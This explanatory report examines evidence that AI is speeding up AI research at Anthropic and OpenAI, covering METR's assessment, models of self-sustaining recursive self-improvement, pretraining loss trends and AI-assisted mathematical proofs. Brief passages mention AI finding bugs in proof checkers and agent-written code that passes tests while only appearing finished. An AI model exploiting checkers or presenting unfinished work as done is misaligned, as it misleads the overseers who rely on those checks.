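Kwa, a researcher at the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that 8 times the code still implies a large gain (Kwa, 2026). He calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. In a simple model where code and everything else a researcher does count equally, 8 times the code gives 8^(1/2), or 2.8, times the research. If code counts for only a fifth, the gain is 8^(1/5),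 or 1.5, times.

Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the claim is very unlikely to be literally true. AI would have to be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, four times as fast.

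AI can increase the speed of work more than its value. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude did not free four years of anyone's time. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

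The measure closest to designing a successor is the share of research and development that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the work Claude led may have been easier than the rest.

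### Claude's choices at 129 moments

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can judge what to try next. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice.

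Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic had selected these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, so the model was easier to favor than it would have been in a fair sample of research decisions. The judge could also see that the researcher's choice had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge could not count any hidden problems against it.

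Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's answers. It also shows that the models would often have replaced a good decision with a worse one. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when researchers have gone wrong and 20% when they have not, it would win more than half of comparisons overall only if researchers went wrong more than two thirds of the time.

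The improvement between models is better evidence than either score alone, because both models faced the same 129 moments, but it amounts to only about 17 decisions.

### METR's assessment

METR had access to much more information than these published figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

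METR said on November 5 that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores using Ho and colleagues' method. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

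That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from how METR chose to analyse the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

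METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but says this judgement is very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

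Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

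Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it too had to rely on what the company chose to provide.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the speedup is slightly above or below twofold matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to the abilities of the company's models. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed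 much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that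 version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The benchmark data cannot settle this, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above a doubling. A company that waits for clear proof of a doubling may therefore act long after it happens.

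### Other explanations for the faster trend

In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic may just have gained the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

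METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes only the current pace mostly to AI. Future scores could help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic had a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope. If AI is contributing more and more, the line should get steeper, unless new improvements become harder to find as fast as AI's contribution grows.

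*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the same data differently, with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model than its earlier ones, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The fit is quite good. Such a jump would not recur unless Anthropic introduced a still larger kind of model, but even this version leaves a substantial acceleration to explain.

Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that the result is no less important if AI contributed little to it. If progress sped up without much more research effort, each unit of effort must now produce more progress than people thought. That would make it easier for AI to speed up its own development later.

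### How much labour a doubling requires

If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which combines the two sources of better models:

effective compute = M × T.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the combined effect of all the compute multipliers that researchers have found. Suppose that each of these two factors used to grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute grew 16-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute has to grow 256-fold (16 × 16). If training compute still grows only fourfold, the combined effect of the multipliers has to grow 64-fold in a year, which would have taken three years at the old rate (4 × 4 × 4).

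Finding compute multipliers takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two count about equally, so that

rate of progress in M ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, tripling the rate of development takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

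The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the same arithmetic to METR's main estimate, its lower estimate for all developers and the two ends of its range. The last column assumes that labour counts for only a third and experiment compute for two thirds. Each figure is a multiple of the old pace or amount.

| Overall progress | Progress in compute multipliers | Labour, if it counts for half | Labour, if it counts for a third |
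|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 111 |

Cotra's own best guess is a little higher, about ten times. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. In the past, Anthropic kept up by hiring more people, but its workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate.

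Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to every researcher having ten days of work time for each day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many researchers would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

These reports are weak evidence, though, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. The March figure of 4 times also gives a lower estimate of overall progress. If labour counts for half, that figure would double progress in compute multipliers and raise overall progress by a factor of 1.5.

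### When the loop sustains itself

Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speedup keeps compounding, but it may not. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can get faster in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Anthropic's doubled pace therefore does not show that each model is better than the last at designing models, which recursive self-improvement requires.

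Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term RSI and ask when an acceleration would sustain itself. By this they mean that AI would keep making progress faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In a simple form of their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

g = R^λ / A^β.

A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the compute needed for a given capability. R is research effort, which combines people, AI agents and experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, often written as r in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

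If λ and β are both one, then g = R/A. When algorithms become 10% better, researchers need 10% more effort just to keep improving them at the same rate. But better algorithms also produce more capable models, which can supply some of that effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

(λ/β) × k_R × k_C > 1.

Here k_C measures how much better algorithms raise capability, and k_R measures how much greater capability raises research effort.

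Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate k_C at 6.5 from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means a 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 points to a model's score. For the product of λ/β, k_C and k_R to exceed one, k_R must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

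There is almost no direct evidence on k_R, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. If researchers are now 4 times as productive, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. At that rate, a 10% improvement in algorithms would raise research effort by only about 5%, and growth would slow by about 4%. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

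The 9% estimate is probably too high because it treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. If labour counts for half of research effort, 4 times the labour gives only twice the effort, which lowers the estimate to about 4% per point.

The threshold of 15% may also be too high. It is based on algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year, but Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI guesses tenfold. If research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 9% at the sixfold rate and 7% at the tenfold rate. The estimate of 9% would then roughly equal the first threshold and exceed the second. The calculation shows what to measure, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether the loop can sustain itself.

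Cunningham and colleagues think that k_R is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's more recent figures do not clearly show such a rise. Staff estimates of the productivity multiplier from AI went from about 4 in March to about 12 by November. In dprkay's version of the graph, METR's trend is 29 points a year, or about 17 points in seven months. Tripling over 17 points is a gain of about 7% per point, slightly less than the earlier 9%. This comparison is only a rough check because it mixes a formal poll with informal reports.

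Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, summarised its conclusions in a July 2026 note published by METR, where they both work. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more definite in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028.

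### Compute as a bottleneck

Much of this depends on whether extra labour remains useful when the compute for experiments is limited. Cotra's square-root formula assumes that more labour always helps, though by less each time. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, the rate of progress might instead be

2 / (1/labour + 1/experiment compute),

with both inputs measured relative to their old levels. With experiment compute at 1, nine times the labour gives a rate of 1.8, and even unlimited labour gives only 2. Researchers would have far more ideas than they could test.

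In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which kind of formula is closer to the truth by estimating how easily labour can replace research compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave conflicting answers.

Davidson thinks METR's result now rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck. Under the formula above, progress in compute multipliers could at most double. If half of all progress comes from training compute, overall progress could reach only 1.5 times its old pace, so no amount of AI labour could double it.

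This argument is good if AI did double the pace. But if the true speedup is 1.4 times, as METR found when it included all developers, the strict formula still works and implies nine times the labour. Cotra's formula gives the same labour figure for an overall doubling. Staff reports that AI makes them about ten times as fast therefore fit either speedup.

Davidson also accepts that a bottleneck could appear later. Some algorithmic improvements may be useful only in larger models, as the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

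C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability. While A is lower than T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A reaches T, further improvements do nothing until developers have more training compute. A loop that improved only algorithms would then stall, even if AI could do all the research.

A loop can also stall because AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing architectures. Code, for example, can get faster only until it reaches the limits of the chips. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow as the remaining work became the bottleneck. In the model, this is a growth spurt, and a year of faster progress at Anthropic could be one.

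Claude writes code at Anthropic faster than people can review it, so human review now limits how quickly the company can use that code. An automated Claude reviewer helps. Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Money could relieve some of these limits. More capable models earn more revenue, which a company can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop can make an acceleration self-sustaining even when better algorithms alone would not. It works more slowly because companies have to build the chips and data centres. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

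### Progress on tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where agents do best. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI steadily improves at optimising algorithms but not at broader skills such as research taste. The loop could still accelerate, because it needs only the skills that improve algorithms. But it might never produce a major breakthrough, such as a model that learns efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

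In that case, AI could speed up development a great deal while people still had to supply new frameworks, as the new-theory argument predicts. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far less data and keeps updating its weights while in use. Sutton and Javed consider such continual learning essential to intelligence, and a system could find it without looking for a new paradigm.

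## OpenAI's measurements of agent success and pretraining loss

OpenAI has published an estimate of how often its agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. Anthropic's figures show how much work Claude does, but not its success rate on such tasks. OpenAI has also published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a rare record of how fast next-word prediction is improving.

### From research intern to researcher

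*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a goal the company had set the previous autumn. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

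The intern could be built even if the new-theory argument is right, because people still choose the problem. The researcher would be a better test of that argument. The definition of the intern also omits how often the system has to succeed.

OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. For every workday of human labour, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days, up from less than one before June. This figure measures running time, including time spent on failed experiments, although Kahn describes it as three days of research output.

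OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. Between January and August, agents did more of every type, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the text. That share understates planning's importance, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

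### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

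Agents finish 35% of six-hour tasks. If a six-hour task were equivalent to two three-hour tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, they would finish only 21%. The difference suggests that an agent that can do the first half of a task can often do the rest. It may also mean that researchers delegate long tasks only when they expect them to go well.

OpenAI explained in September that it estimates success by having an AI agent review records of researchers' sessions and classify the outcomes, leaving out sessions where the outcome is uncertain. It also estimates task length, as the time a person would have needed. If the November figures use the same method, they probably over-represent tasks with clear results, and they depend on the classifier recognising work that only looks finished. METR's *Notes* shows how much this can matter, reporting that software project maintainers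 would reject roughly half of the recent agent-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Success also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. With equal numbers of these two kinds of task, it would be 52%. If monitoring made up only a quarter of them, it would be 39%, even with no change in the agents' abilities. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from a change in the tasks, though this probably can't fully explain a doubling.

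Agents also need steering. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's view in November was still that "humans are still central to AI development".

### More experiments and more discoveries

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company thinks agents are speeding up its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as its counts of code and experiments. One reason is that the compute available for experiments also grew, so agents may not account for the whole increase in experiments.

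Another reason is that an experiment is only one step towards a better model. Researchers also have to think of an improvement, build a way to test it at scale, interpret the result and combine it with everything else in the main training run. Suppose a team runs 20 experiments a week and has time to interpret 25. If agents increase the number of experiments to 60, the team can learn from only five more, unless agents also do the interpreting. The extra experiments may also be less valuable, because the team would already have tried its most promising ideas.

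OpenAI's security restrictions in August show that total computing use can stay nearly level even when the work changes. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, the most capable ones, fell by 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving computing power to other models, so total use barely changed.

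### Loss on OpenAI's own code

Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss on November 22 and proposed using loss to set common limits on how fast companies advance. The figures are log-perplexities, which are the average loss per token.

Suppose a model gives the next three correct tokens in a program probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%. Its loss is

−(ln 0.50 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.40) / 3 = 1.00,

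and its perplexity is e^1.00, or 2.7. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

The test text comes from OpenAI's private codebase. An OpenAI researcher calls this codebase a very good held-out test because it is not publicly available, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation between the company's researchers. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the losses. The last column below shows the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token for each loss.

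| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that made major advances in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to bring further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

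### A fall seven times as fast

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used OpenAI's figures for 13 models. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two joined straight lines, which amounts to

L(t) = c − 0.022t − 0.134 × max(0, t − t₀).

Here t is time in years, t₀ is February 2026 and c is a constant. Before t₀, the loss falls by 0.022 a year. Afterwards it falls by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

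Loss fell slowly on average before 2026, but unevenly. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, which is about as much as the fitted line falls in the whole period before the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss is therefore falling much faster in 2026 than during the plateau before it, but not obviously faster than it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

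An acceleration is still surprising, because the scaling law predicts diminishing returns. If compute grows at a steady rate g, measured as the yearly change in its logarithm, the law implies that

speed of the fall = b × g × (L − L0).

As the loss L approaches its floor, L0, each year's growth in compute lowers it by less. To make the loss fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, a company would have to multiply g by seven. If its compute had been doubling every year, it would have to grow 128-fold a year (2^7). If its compute had been growing by 30% a year, it would have to grow about sixfold a year (1.3^7). Better algorithms or data could substitute for some of the compute.

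The total improvement since GPT-4 is less extraordinary. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the effective compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, which roughly matches published fits, or about 1,000 times with the same exponent and a floor of 0.4. At the 16-fold yearly growth that Cotra assumed for the period before AI sped up research, those increases would take about 16 months and two and a half years, respectively. OpenAI took more than three years. Much of the acceleration could therefore be making up for slower progress earlier, though the exponent comes from other kinds of text and may not suit OpenAI's code.

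### Compute, ideas and data

The blogger gw argues for this kind of explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). By gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used compute it had been unable to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. The Decoder reports that he also called GPT-5.5 the result of a two-year research effort.

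A backlog is the best-supported explanation for the start of the acceleration. The dates fit, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The early part of the fall in loss therefore brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a larger model. If a backlog also explains the rest, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used it up.

Ideas found by AI are a less likely cause of the bend. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so a model that appeared in March mostly uses research from 2025. Agents could have contributed more to later models, but OpenAI has not published evidence that agents discovered the improvements. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in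 mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Better data could have contributed at any stage. Patel and Han found in small experiments that data had improved pretraining more than model recipes had. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) suggests that some of the gains may come from routine work such as deciding how much code to include. The test text here is code, so a model trained on more code could score better without improving as much at predicting anything else.

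The measurement may also have changed. Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90, but if the new one splits it into 90 longer tokens, the average is 1.00. Without a correction, the switch would make newer models look worse. It could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it came too early to cause the bend in 2026.

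The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small set is less of a problem when every model predicts the same text, because an unusually hard passage affects them all. But it could still skew the comparison if the text happens to suit newer models, for example because AI wrote some of the code in it. Results on several kinds of held-out text would help to rule this out.

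Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of date. If the recent models lay on the same curve as the older ones, compute would explain the fall in loss. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better algorithms or data. Davidson notes that the benefit of many algorithms grows with training compute, so the effects of compute and better algorithms would still be hard to separate completely.

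Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, falls over time, as OpenAI's does. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

### What better prediction leaves out

OpenAI's record is strong evidence that next-token prediction could still be improved in late 2025. The loss had barely changed for nearly three years, so a reasonable person could have concluded otherwise, but it then fell quickly in models that still predicted the next token. OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so the improvements may include substantial new designs, but they did not require replacing the basic objective.

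The record covers only part of what makes a successor better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined a broader set of reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or web text, but it may not apply to the leading companies' models.

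Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider it plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that pretraining is already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, agents could reach that point without improving pretraining. This forecast cannot be tested against the loss record.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach on OpenAI's code, so it is unclear how long refinement can continue. Going from a model with a loss of 0.76 to a successor in Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about five or six months at the 2026 pace, or about three years at the earlier pace.

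A new paradigm might be better without improving this measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. They also point out that loss becomes harder to interpret if a company trains models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words. An agent that judged every idea by next-token loss could therefore reject a better way of learning that made next-token prediction worse.

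## Whether AI can produce new theory: the evidence from mathematics

The new-theory argument depends on the assumption that today's systems cannot create deep theory. Experiments in machine learning rarely test this, because most give an agent only a few hours and reward even small gains. Mathematics is a harder test, and in late 2026 AI systems answered several open questions that people had failed to answer for generations.

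### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. The number of primes up to x is close to

Li(x) = ∫ dt / ln t, taken from 2 to x.

The logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is only about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never exceeds some constant times √x ln x. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. The Clay Mathematics Institute later offered $1 million for a proof, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

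On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version, which gives similar control over primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long, probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

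Alpöge says he set the direction. He had Claude combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he identified the matching situation in the real one, after which Claude far outpaced him.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a similar problem about polynomials. The method counts points by building a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. If the polynomial has degree D and a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N × m ≤ D, so for a given degree, a higher multiplicity allows fewer points. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude imitated differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, which are established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X steps long, and Alpöge expected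 that length alone to astonish other mathematicians.

Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept every step. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of them, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that developers wanted such checkers because AI had become very good at finding bugs in ordinary checkers. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

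Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI. His page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. Anthropic has also used Claude to shorten the Lean code by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

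### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Google DeepMind's result, posted on December 2, concerns number systems in which unique factorisation can fail. An ordinary whole number breaks into primes in only one way, but if we also allow multiples of √−5, the number 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Each such system, called a quadratic field, has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

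In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups, including how many elements have the identity as their fifth power. Every group has at least one such element, the identity itself. They predicted that the average number is exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields, which are built from square roots of negative numbers. For example, the average would be 2 if a quarter of the fields had five such elements and the rest had one.

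DeepMind's agents proved this. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the version for three in 1971, but nobody had even shown that the average for five stays finite. The best earlier bound, from 2000, limited the total count over fields of size up to X to roughly X^(5/4), as 新智元 explains in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The number of fields grows in proportion to X, so the bound allowed the average to grow like X^(1/4), which is 1,000 when X is a trillion.

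Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, guided the work and was the only human collaborator. Two multi-agent systems running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the reasoning. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, Cogentic, generated the arguments. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, where they passed every check without added assumptions. A second paper shows that class numbers, the sizes of class groups, are divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

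### New concepts or new combinations

Both proofs extend known methods. Claude combined Stepanov's strategy with theta lifts, and 新智元 likens the DeepMind agents' approach to a "double cube", apparently a reference to the cubes of numbers that Manjul Bhargava used to explain the 1971 result. But a combination of known methods can itself be a major idea. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof" and look forward to mathematicians explaining them. Until someone explains them, it's hard to say whether the proof contains a concept that will be useful beyond this problem.

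The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that models can only apply techniques in ways people have already worked out, which is one version of the new-theory argument. They are weaker evidence that AI can create frameworks. People posed both questions, in 1859 and 1984, and in both cases a specialist was involved.

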